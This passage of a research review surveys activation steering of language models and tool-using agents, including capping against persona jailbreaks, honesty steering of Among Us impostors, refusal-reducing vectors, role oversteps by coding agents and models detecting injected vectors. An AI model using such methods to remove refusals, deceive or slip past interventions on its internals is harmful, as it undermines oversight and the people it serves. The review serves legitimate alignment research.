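The rate ω and the exponent k control how fast the dose falls. With ω = 1 and k = 3, for example, a starting dose of 600 drops to 75 at the second token and to about 1 at the eighth. Xie's settings for maths problems reduced the dose to 1 within eight or nine tokens. Xie steered Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. A constant dose could make the model write "Since Since Since" instead of solving the problem. The decaying dose started the model on a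 step-by-step solution and then left it to finish.

Reducing the steering strength over time suits behaviour that the model will continue once it has begun. For formatting rules such as writing only in lower case, Xie kept the strength constant. An agent generates text hundreds of times in one task, so reducing the strength also requires choosing when t starts. If t counts tokens from the start of the task, steering has almost ended before the first tool call. If t restarts whenever the model begins to write, the agent is steered briefly at every step, and each brief period of steering has lasting effects.

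Belitsky and colleagues go further and edit the model's state only once. They let the model process the prompt, then change the stored keys and values of its last token at every layer:

K′ = K + c_K S_K

V′ = V + c_V S_V

The steering vectors S_K and S_V are average differences between prompts whose examples include worked reasoning and prompts whose examples give only the answer. The coefficients c_K and c_V control the steering strength. Stored keys and values do not pass through the network again, so edits do not compound from one layer to the next.

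The edit clearly changed how the models wrote. The average answer from Llama-3.1-8B grew from 156 tokens to 297 as the model reasoned at greater length. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.6% on a set of science questions but fell from 76.3% to 75.8% on maths word problems. All of these were single answers of a few hundred tokens, too short to show how long the effect of one edit lasts.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering a single token can be enough to steer a response. In their example, a user asks how to synthesise a dangerous drug. The software adds a vector only to the last token of the prompt, and the model writes "Sorry" and continues with a refusal. They call this prefix steering and tested it on four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem.

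Steering only one or five tokens and then stopping often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, with better scores on tests of general ability. Stopping abruptly also compared well with reducing the steering strength gradually. Steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one, but generally preserved less ability.

A refusal is probably the easiest case for this method. Once a chat model has written "Sorry", its training makes a refusal the natural continuation, so the word itself accounts for most of the effect. The answer formats are a harder test, because the model reasons through the problem before writing the answer in the required form. A brief intervention at the start still had an effect there. Zhu and Zhu do not know whether the altered internal state or the generated text carries the effect forward. Compaction in an agent would help distinguish the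 two, because the scaffold discards the edited cache and keeps only the summary.

A one-off edit may also share the main weakness of a prompt, which is that its influence can fade as the context grows. Zhu and Zhu prove that, if all other activations stay fixed, steering one existing token can change an attention head's output exactly as adding one token to the prompt would. They present this as a reason to expect lasting effects, but the edited token can affect later tokens only through attention, so its influence should fade too.

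Another of their results gives a sense of the size of this problem. They ask what dose β on a single token j would match a dose λ on a whole set of tokens S. Their approximate answer is

β = λ · Σ_(i in S) a_i / a_j

where a_i is the attention weight of token i before steering. If attention is even, matching a dose of 0.1 on 128 tokens takes a dose of 12.8 on one token. Matching it on 10,000 tokens takes a dose of 1,000, whereas the largest additive dose they considered for controlling behaviour was 10. They point out that a match in attention output is not necessarily the best setting for behaviour, so these numbers show how the requirement grows and not what an operator should use.

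Over a long task, constant steering seems to keep its strength but build up, while a one-off edit adds little to the context and probably fades. Repeating a short push at intervals would be a compromise, and it would also let an operator change course during a conversation. *Memory Inception* (2026) tests mid-conversation changes in dialogues of 8, 16 or 24 turns. A user asks for a change of direction at turn 5, 9 or 13, and a judge model scores only the replies after that. The main comparison uses the 8-turn dialogues, so most of the evidence covers only a few turns after the change.

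### Steering only when the model drifts

Conditional steering uses the model's activations, rather than a fixed schedule, to determine when to intervene. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) apply this to a model's persona, the character it plays. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as themselves. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation as the ordinary assistant minus its average activation across the roles it fully adopted.

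Lu and colleagues used the axis to measure how three models drifted during conversations. Three other models simulated the users, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects. In conversations about coding and writing, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within the normal range for the assistant. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far towards the other end of the axis. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

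This drift seems to depend on what the user says, not on length alone. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the models in the assistant's range, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience drew them away. In one conversation, after a user had persuaded Qwen to play a broker of insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back into range without steering. Constant steering would be unnecessary for much of such a conversation, which is a good argument for conditional steering.

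Their method, activation capping, replaces h with

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v (how far h points along v), and τ is the lowest projection the software allows. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same. If it is below τ, the software adds just enough of v to h to raise the projection to τ.

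Suppose a residual stream has only two entries, with an axis v = (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold τ = 5. A token with h = (3, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which is 2.4 below the threshold. Capping adds 2.4 times v and gives h′ = (4.44, 2.92), whose projection is exactly 5. A token with h = (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so capping doesn't change it. Constant steering at a dose of 2.4 would have raised both projections, the second from 7 to 9.4.

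Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. They tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks that assigned the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% of replies harmful. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

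Each trial in the jailbreak test was a single question, so the test does not measure persistence. Lu and colleagues also replayed a few longer conversations with the same user messages and capping on. In one, an unsteered Llama had gradually come to encourage a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, capping stopped Qwen from endorsing a user's growing belief that they had discovered a conscious AI. These replays show that capping can keep working throughout a conversation that had gone wrong without it. But the user's later messages were replies to the unsteered model, so the replays do not show how a real user would have reacted to the capped one.

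The axis may measure the wrong thing for the coding agent. Coding conversations barely moved along it, yet coding agents in other experiments increasingly broke rules as they worked. An agent can edit a file outside the payments folder while still sounding like a helpful assistant, and capping would change nothing. Capping protects against drift along one direction, so an operator has to know in advance which direction the failure will take and have a vector for it. The models tested were also dense networks with no reasoning training or with reasoning switched off, unlike many of the models that now run as agents.

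### Stronger corrections and their cost

Herbster and colleagues use larger conditional corrections than capping does. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the activations of, say, honest and dishonest replies. The classifier supplies both the direction v and the threshold m, the point at which it considers both equally likely. For a token whose projection ρ is below m, they use one of two rules. Target projection moves the token to a fixed value s:

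h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Mirror projection reflects it to the other side of the threshold, scaled by a dose α:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

Both leave tokens above m unchanged. Capping is the special case of target projection in which the target equals the threshold. Continuing the example with a threshold of 5, a target of 8 and a mirror dose of 1, the rules would treat four tokens as follows:

| Projection before steering | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.6 |
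|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering, dose 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5 |
| Capping | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Target projection | 7 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Mirror projection | 7 | 5.5 | 6 | 7.4 |

The actual experiments used much higher doses. At the mirror dose of 4 used for honesty, the last token would end up at 21.8. The conditional methods change only selected tokens, but they change those tokens by a large amount.

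The methods were tested in dialogues with Llama-3.3-70B, under system prompts that instructed it to behave badly. In 20 dialogues of five turns, the model played an agent responsible for a serious failure, such as publishing a secret key, and the user asked about a different aspect of the failure each turn. Constant steering and both projection methods kept the model honest and coherent throughout. However, the model repeated itself across turns most under constant steering, while under mirror projection it did so about as much as an honest, unsteered model.

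The gap widened in longer dialogues. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, all three methods kept the model compassionate, and the two projection methods avoided the loss of coherence already seen under constant steering. Under constant steering, the share of four-word sequences repeated within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% over the conversation. It rose less with target projection and stayed stable with mirror projection. The traits also persisted in Qwen3.6-27B in the same dialogues. The team also reports that honesty steering works in the social deduction game Among Us.

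These results support the idea that steering fewer tokens leaves less to accumulate. They also show that a plain constant vector does not always cause the collapse seen with Qwen3-8B, because here it kept the trait for ten turns with a milder loss of quality. The two experiments used different models, traits and doses, so they cannot show which of these differences matters most.

Conditional methods depend heavily on where the threshold falls. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the unsteered Llama scored 82.2%. Mirror projection towards honesty lowered this to 78.9%, but target projection lowered it to 65.8%, a bigger loss than the 13 points under constant steering. On Llama, ordinary exam text unrelated to honesty fell below the threshold, so the software treated neutral tokens as dishonest and moved them all to a distant target. On Qwen3.6-27B, target projection lowered the score by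 less than one point.

Capping may tolerate a badly placed threshold better because it makes the smallest correction needed to meet the threshold. Lu and colleagues set τ near the average projection of ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably changes many harmless tokens too, yet their benchmark scores held up. Mirror projection has a similar safeguard because it barely moves a token just below the threshold.

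An agent's context contains a lot of neutral text, such as code, file listings and error messages. If this text falls below the threshold, a method meant to act occasionally will act at almost every token, and the build-up it was supposed to prevent can return. Measuring the share of tokens the software changes on real tool output late in a run would reveal this. The measurement takes little compute, because checking the threshold added no detectable time per token in Herbster and colleagues' timing test. It would have to be repeated for each agent, and the dose would have to be chosen again too, because the right dose differs between chat and tool use.

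## Steering vectors in agents that use tools

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, tested whether a dose tuned in ordinary chat carries over when the same model runs as an agent. The study gave models the same requests both as plain chat messages and as episodes in ReAct, a common agent format in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result (called an observation) and then continues. The vector was the average activation on 128 harmful requests minus the average on 128 harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse, so the share of harmless requests that the model refuses measures the dose's effect.

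The first version of the paper compared the two settings by dividing the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. The current version rejects this ratio because, as noted earlier, it changes with the dose. For refusals of harmless requests, the first version reported a ratio of 0.057 for Llama-3.1-8B and at least 3.68 for Qwen2.5-7B. Those values would mean that, compared with chat, the vector was almost useless in the Llama agent and almost four times as strong in the Qwen agent.

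### Why a test at one dose misleads

A dose-response curve shows how often a behaviour appears at each dose. It is often S-shaped. Small doses do almost nothing, the behaviour then becomes more common over a fairly narrow range, and larger doses add little. Pinto fits each curve with a four-parameter logistic function, which can be written as

R(α) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−s(α − m)))

L is the rate at very low doses, U is the rate where the curve levels off, and s is the curve's steepness. The half-maximal dose, m, is the dose that gives a rate halfway between L and U. Pharmacologists compare drugs in the same way because it separates the dose a patient needs from the drug's largest possible effect, whereas a ratio taken at one dose mixes the two.

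Suppose two curves rise from 0% to 100% with a steepness of 0.2 and differ only in their half-maximal dose, which is 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent. The two doses are those reported earlier for Qwen2.5-7B, and the rest of the example is simplified.

| Dose | Refusals in chat | Refusals in the agent | Agent divided by chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.7% | 24.6% | About 9 |
| 27 | 23.1% | 78.2% | 3.4 |
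| 45 | 91.7% | 99.2% | 1.1 |

The scaffold appears to make steering nine times as strong at a dose of 15 but makes almost no difference at a dose of 45, so testing only one of these doses would give a misleading picture of its effect.

The original ratios probably arose because each compared the agent with chat at a single dose. The Qwen2.5-7B figure came from a dose of 24, which was above the half-maximal dose in the agent but below the one in chat. The Llama figure came from a dose of 4, which was below the half-maximal dose in both chat (4.84) and the agent (5.85). The Llama agent needed only about a fifth more of the vector than chat to reach half the maximal effect, but at a dose of 4 it seemed to have lost 94% of the effect.

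Opposite shifts can even produce similar ratios. Pinto compared 80 pairs of test points, each with one point from a setting where the agent needed less of the vector and one from Llama, which needed more. In 9 pairs, the two ratios' margins of error overlapped.

Real curves are more complicated than those in the example. Pinto's tests rejected the hypothesis that the agent's curve is simply the chat curve moved sideways. The lowest ratio for Qwen2.5-7B was below 1, which the example's curves could not produce because the agent's curve is higher at every dose. The half-maximal dose is a better summary than the ratio, but an operator who needs a particular refusal rate has to look at the whole curve.

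### How the scaffold changes the dose

The half-maximal dose for inducing refusals was 38% lower in the agent setting than in chat for both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. It was 21% higher for Llama-3.1-8B and not detectably different for Qwen2.5-3B. Pinto also steered models to refuse fewer harmful requests, which took a smaller dose in the agent setting than in chat for both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

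The steering vector was still close to its chat strength when it reached the agent's late layers, although this was measured only on a fixed stretch of the system prompt, not on text late in a run. The size of the residual stream also does not seem to explain the shift. If an agent's longer prompt made each token's residual-stream vector longer, the same dose would be a smaller relative change and the agent would need a larger dose, but most of the models needed a smaller one.

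The agent format is the most likely cause. For the first version, Pinto built up the agent's prompt one part at a time, starting with a line about the agent's role, then adding the thought-action-observation format, the tool descriptions and finally a working loop with tool results. With the vector that reduces refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, adding the format accounted for the whole change, and no other part had a detectable effect. The format also had the largest effect in Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B. These tests used the ratio that Pinto later rejected, but a re-analysis of the Gemma data using half-maximal doses again pointed to the format.

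This would make calibration easier, because a shift that comes from the format is present before the first tool result, and a short test in the real scaffold can detect it. If a growing context diluted the vector instead, the right steering strength would keep changing as the agent worked. Further changes could still occur later in a long run.

The two conditions also differed in a way Pinto did not intend to test. The chat prompt included a sentence encouraging the model to comply, and the agent's prompt did not. Without that sentence, refusals might be easier to induce in the agent, but they should also be harder to remove. Yet the required dose fell both for inducing refusals and for removing them.

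The models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the dummy tools returned fixed values. The runs were also short. The logs do not record the exact number of turns, but at least 73% of the Llama runs near the half-maximal dose went through five turns. In another setting, Pinto could confirm this for only 4% of runs.

Llama is the only one of the five models in which the dose clearly rose. Its shift is no longer statistically significant when Pinto leaves out the highest doses, where the real vector separates chat from agent no better than random vectors do. But the rules for including a setting made upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones, so upward shifts may occur in more than one model in five.

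Pinto also tried to predict the shift from measurements taken before a model generates any text, but the method failed on the first new model. For now, an operator has to measure the curve for each agent. Agents in these tests broke the ReAct format more often as the dose rose, so a dose that looks safe in chat could leave an agent unable to call its tools. The operator should therefore also check whether the agent still follows its format.

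### Steering while the agent reads and while it writes

The operator also has to choose which tokens to steer. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* compared steering every token, steering only while the model read its input, and steering only while it wrote. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, worked through 50 ReAct scenarios of up to five turns. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. It received saved tool responses so that outside changes could not affect the comparison.

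Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. These are the results for the autonomy vector at a dose of 2:

| Tokens steered | Questions to the user per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario | Effect on other tool calls, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | – |
| All | 0.12 | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| Only while reading | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| Only while writing | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

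The paper's explanation is that the model's processing of the input determines whether it will act or ask, and that its recurrent layers carry this outcome forward as it writes. Recurrent layers pass a running state from one token to the next instead of using ordinary attention to look back at earlier tokens. They make up three quarters of this model's layers, so the result may not apply to standard transformers.

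The dose could also explain the missing effect. The earlier experiments with Gemma and Llama models showed that steering only output tokens can require a dose many times larger than steering the prompt as well. The 35-billion-parameter model received doses of only 1 and 2 while writing, which may have been too weak. An agent's earlier messages and tool results also become part of its input. If the software reprocessed the conversation at each turn, steering the model only while it read its input would have covered most of the transcript.

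In Qwen2.5-7B, a standard transformer, Pinto found instead that applying the refusal-reducing vector only to the prompt had little effect. Copying the steered internal state of the first prompt into an unsteered run, then letting the model write without the vector, changed refusals by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 50 points for full steering.

In another test, Pinto applied the vector either only before the first tool result, while the model read the prompt and wrote its first thought, or only after that result. Steering throughout gained 47.5 points, steering only before the result gained 42.0, and steering only afterwards gained none. Together, the two tests suggest that the vector had to be active while the model wrote its first thought.

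Each of these episodes had one main decision, whether to refuse, and the agent had probably made it by the time the first tool result arrived. The test therefore does not show that a vector stops working late in a run. A coding agent repeatedly chooses where to edit, and a vector that supports the folder rule would need to be active each time.

The five-trait study also shows that a half-maximal dose is not always meaningful. With the vector for eagerness to use tools, the share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38% to 58% at a dose of 2. At a dose of 3 it fell to 26%, and the agent made 4.26 calls per scenario instead of 1.34, most of them web searches. Because tool use fell before it rose, the curve has no single midpoint, and an operator who stopped at a dose of 2 would conclude that the vector reduces tool use.

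### Steering the choice of a tool

Some methods steer an agent only when it chooses its next step. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had models begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". They averaged the activations at the marker that opens a reasoning heading, subtracted the average at the marker that opens a tool heading, and added the result wherever a new heading was about to begin. This pushes the model away from the tool without steering the rest of its text.

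They tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector reduced tool use on all three kinds of task, but the cost varied:

| Task and tool | Tool calls per question | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, running code | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0 → 48.3 |
| Questions about current facts, web search | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56.0 → 45.0 |
| Vague requests, asking the user | 3.77 → 1.32 | 70.2 → 55.2 |

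Many of the tool calls in maths were evidently unnecessary. In the other tasks, the model needed outside information, and the vector suppressed useful calls along with useless ones. Removing the vector's direction from the activations raised tool use in every model, but this generally lowered scores too.

In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by first estimating whether the request needs a tool. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a simple classifier could detect this almost perfectly from the activations, yet the models failed to call a tool in more than 80% of the cases that needed one. Their method adds a vector when the classifier is confident that a tool is needed, subtracts it when confident that none is, and otherwise does nothing.

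The software makes this change only at the last token of the prompt, not at the generated tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the vector raised the probability of tokens that start a tool call by about 5.5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by about the same amount. Random vectors had almost no effect. An agent that makes hundreds of calls would need a new estimate before each one, because a tool that was necessary at step 5 may be unnecessary at step 6.

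### Keeping agents to their roles

A role, like the folder rule, applies throughout a task rather than to a single tool call. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) steered teams of software development agents with separate roles, such as programmer and code reviewer. A reviewer that rewrites the code instead of commenting on it oversteps its role, and the extra text can confuse the agents that read it next.

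The researchers ran the model on the same task with and without the role instruction and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. The resulting vector imitates the effect of one part of the prompt, and software can add it again at every token the agent writes. They also trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that the agent is overstepping. The update is

h′ = h + αp·v

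so the push is weak when the agent is keeping to its role and strongest when it seems about to leave it. They built the vectors and classifiers on one set of software tasks and tested them on 1,200 others. These are the results for ChatDev, an existing multi-agent system, running on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Tasks with at least one overstep | Quality of the software, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Role instruction only | 42.7% | 0.755 |
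| Role instruction and a fixed dose | 5.9% | 0.821 |
| Role instruction and a dose scaled by p | 7.8% | 0.838 |

This measure is demanding because one overstep anywhere in the task counts as a failure. A judge model identified the oversteps. The fixed dose prevented slightly more oversteps than the scaled dose, but Yang and colleagues report that it sometimes produced meaningless text when the agent was already keeping to its role. The scaled dose also reduced the average time per task from 341 to 211 seconds.

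An operator could try building a vector from the folder rule in the same way, to reinforce the rule once its text is a tiny share of the context. This might work less well than it does for roles, because a role affects almost everything an agent writes, while the folder rule matters only when the agent is about to edit a file. An average over many situations might therefore capture little of the rule's effect.

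### Directions from successful and failed runs

On a long task, the operator may not know which behaviour needs correcting. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, look for a useful direction by comparing runs that succeeded with runs that failed. GPT-5.6-sol, a strong OpenAI model, attempted each task four times, and the researchers kept the tasks that had both outcomes. They then fed the text of those attempts through a smaller model and recorded its activations just before each response (B), at the start of the response and at its end. The change during a response is

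r = ½[h(start) + h(end)] − h(B)

The method compares similar moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task rather than subtracting whole runs, because a failed run can contain many sensible steps. It keeps the half of the pairs that differ most in how the model's state changes, and averages their differences in r. The software adds the resulting vector once before each response, at the last token of the input. This is close to the compromise suggested earlier between constant and one-off steering, in which a short push is repeated at intervals.

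The researchers tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They also tried giving the agent written advice to learn from feedback and avoid repeating failed actions.

| Tasks solved out of 89 | Unsteered | Written advice | Simple success-minus-failure vector | Vector from matched moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30 | 31 | 32 | 35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 | 13 | 22 | 23 |
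| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

A gain of five or six tasks could be due to chance in any one model, but it is more convincing because it appeared in all three. The reported gains on 500 difficult exam questions were about 3 to 4 percentage points. However, the vectors came from attempts at tasks in the same benchmarks, so these results don't show whether a vector would help with new work. None of the three comparison methods used a random vector, which would have shown how much the particular direction mattered.

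Steering also shortened the runs. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 13.9 rounds with the vector and 23.3 without it, and made 28 tool calls per task instead of 48. Shorter runs leave less time to drift, but they make comparisons by step harder to interpret. The steered runs still going at round 20 would probably be those on the hardest tasks, so a lower success rate among them would not show that the vector had weakened.

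Du and colleagues have some indirect evidence in favour of reapplying the steering vector. They measured how much of the change caused by new feedback remained as the model responded. On Terminal-Bench, the change was weaker at the end of the response than at the start in 147 of the 148 layers they examined. Steering applied before a response might fade in the same way, though they measured the effect of feedback and not of the steering vector.

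They also cite two related methods. *TACT* (Sui and colleagues, 2026) steers coding agents away from thinking or acting too much, and intervenes when they move from reasoning to acting. *From Actions to Understanding* (Padhi and colleagues, 2026) derives directions for success and failure from agents' trajectories.

### How long the steered agents ran

The Among Us experiment by Herbster and colleagues is a harder test in one respect, because the vector worked against the agent's assigned goal. In the game, impostors secretly eliminate the other players, called crewmates, and have to lie about it when the group discusses whom to vote out. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% in one condition and to 80% in another.

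These are large effects on the outcome of a whole game, but they do not show that the vector kept working throughout, because one honest answer early on could be enough to lose. An impostor would also lose more often if steering made it play badly, so interpreting the win rate requires looking at what the impostors said.

The same problem affects the other studies, which mostly give one score to a whole run:

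| Study | Length of the runs | What one score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, on tool calls | A single reply | Whether the model calls a tool |
| Chen and colleagues | Fewer than five tool calls per question on average | One question |
| Pinto | Short ReAct runs, with the exact number of turns unrecorded | One request |
| *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* | Up to five turns | One scenario |
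| Yang and colleagues | About 24,000 tokens per task with ChatDev and Qwen2.5-7B | One software task |
| Du and colleagues | 13.9 rounds on average with Qwen3.6-27B | One command-line task |
| Herbster and colleagues | One game of Among Us | One game |

None of these studies tracks a vector's effect over hundreds of steps. Pinto's comparison of steering before and after the first tool result comes closest, but it divides a short run at a single point. If the first ten rounds decided the outcome, a vector that stopped working after them could get the same score as one that worked to the end.

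## How models recover from steering

A steering vector can stop working in the middle of a run even if the software keeps adding it at the same dose. The vector is only one influence on the next token. The model also attends to the user's request and to the text it has just written, and layers above the steered one can partly cancel the vector. As a simplification, suppose these influences add up to the log-odds that the next sentence is on topic:

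log-odds = pull of the request + pull of the recent text − push of the vector

Suppose the request adds 2 to the log-odds that the next sentence is on topic, the recent text adds 0, and the steering vector subtracts 3. The log-odds are then −1, which gives a 27% chance of an on-topic sentence. After a few on-topic sentences, the recent text might add 2, which raises the chance to 73% even though the vector still subtracts 3. The model may write those first on-topic sentences by chance, or because an answer that plainly doesn't fit the question makes a correction likely.

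### Restarts in the middle of an answer

The most direct evidence comes from McKenzie and colleagues' experiments with off-topic steering, described earlier. They tested five models on 38 requests, such as how to organise a closet, and steered them with sparse autoencoder features, such as one for culinary terms. They excluded abstract features and any already active in unsteered answers to the same request, so that digressions would be easy to recognise. For each feature, they looked for the steering strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers.

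A judge model split each response into attempts, counting a new attempt only when the steered model said it was starting over, with a phrase such as "let me try again". A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. This definition misses responses that drift back to the topic without comment, and it includes those that improve a bad answer only slightly.

Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of responses, while Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B) each recovered in less than 1%. Size may not be the reason, because the models also differ in architecture and training. The researchers also steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%. They chose the earlier layer because it produced clearer recoveries, and suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance.

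They then tried to make recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B more or less common:

| Condition, all with steering | Responses with a restart | Responses with a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Prompt asks the model to watch for digressions and return to the topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The extra instruction led to more restarts, but about half of the restarts improved the answer with or without it. Training Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction had the same result.

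The researchers found the 26 features by comparing questions paired with their own answers to questions paired with answers to other questions. Only about half of the features were more active on the mismatched pairs, so the set does not simply detect off-topic text. Removing all 26 lowered the recovery rate on 20 new requests from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a drop of only about three responses, from 12 to 9.

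The type of vector seems to matter less than the steering strength. The model recovered in 3.6% of 278 responses steered with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles. Recoveries were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, and at higher strengths the output became too repetitive for the model to correct.

### Noticing a digression and staying on topic

A restart could come from an internal check on the activations or from the off-topic text, which the model reads as it writes. To separate these causes, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the model continue them without steering. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same requests. About 95% of the unsteered corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic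 text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards, with the vector still active. For 447 recoveries, a judge model rated the relevance of three kinds of steered text:

| Steered text | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| An answer written from the beginning | 8.7 |
| A continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
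| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage was as long as the text after the restart, so recent on-topic text seems to account for slightly less than half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could be better context than an ordinary passage, or from internal processes that counter the steering vector. Selection could also explain part of it, because the third row includes only restarts that had improved the answer, while the researchers did not select the other texts for success.

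### Longer outputs and visible reasoning

If off-topic text can trigger a restart, a model that writes more before it answers or acts has more chances to correct itself. The unsteered model corrected 7.0% of the 500-character openings and 13.5% of the 1,100-character ones, but openings longer than that brought no further increase. If each message from a steered agent had an independent 3.8% chance of containing a recovery, about half of runs would include one within 18 messages. A recovery might not last, because steering would continue, but the recovery's text would stay in the context and could make later recoveries easier.

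Models trained to reason write long passages of working before they answer, and often check their own steps. That should give them more opportunities to recover, although McKenzie and colleagues tested no such models. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, a paper by Liu and Sreedhar at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a result that fits this idea. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned from the output of a reasoning model. The questions invited common errors of judgement, such as ignoring how rare something is. In the ordinary Llama, the share of tempting wrong answers was 31% at a steering dose of +5 and 69% at −5. In the reasoning model, the same procedure produced only small, irregular changes at the four layers tested.

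Liu and Sreedhar do not show that the reasoning model recovered from the vector. They derived the steering direction from activations recorded before the model started writing, so it may fit poorly by the time the model reaches an answer. They also did not recalibrate the dose for the reasoning model, and Pinto's dose-response curves show that an uncalibrated dose can easily hide an effect. They limit their claim to fixed vectors at the scale they tested.

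Other experiments have steered reasoning successfully. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for each layer of four base models. On two sets of maths problems, the vectors matched, and in several cases exceeded, the accuracy gained by training all the weights. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a single feature at the first generated token. In Llama-3.3-70B, this matched or beat a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and produced much shorter answers. It helped little once a model was already reasoning.

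Steering more often does not necessarily help. In *ChainSearch* (2026), vectors meant to make reasoning more accurate changed more answers when applied before every arithmetic step than when applied only before the first, but most of the additional changes were for the worse. What a vector suppresses may also matter. Phrases like "wait, that's not right" express doubt, so a vector like the one in *VERS* could suppress the restarts that would otherwise help a model recover.

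### Whether models detect injected vectors

Some models can report an injected vector before it has affected their text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard models never claimed to detect one. The models reported the injection at the start of their replies, so they could not have inferred it from their own output.

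Models seem better at detecting that something is unusual than at identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B. At the most favourable layer, the model reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies, but it did not name the right concept in more than 14% at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Some of the reports also reflect a tendency to say yes. At one of the better settings, the steered model said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often.

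*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the entire apparent effect in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to a general shift towards answering "yes". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids yes-or-no questions by asking which of ten positions in the text contained the injection. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters did better than chance.

A model can sometimes detect a steering vector after it has been removed. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model about it in the second turn, so the only evidence was in the KV cache. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt also explained how a model might access such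 information, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The same explanation made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate.

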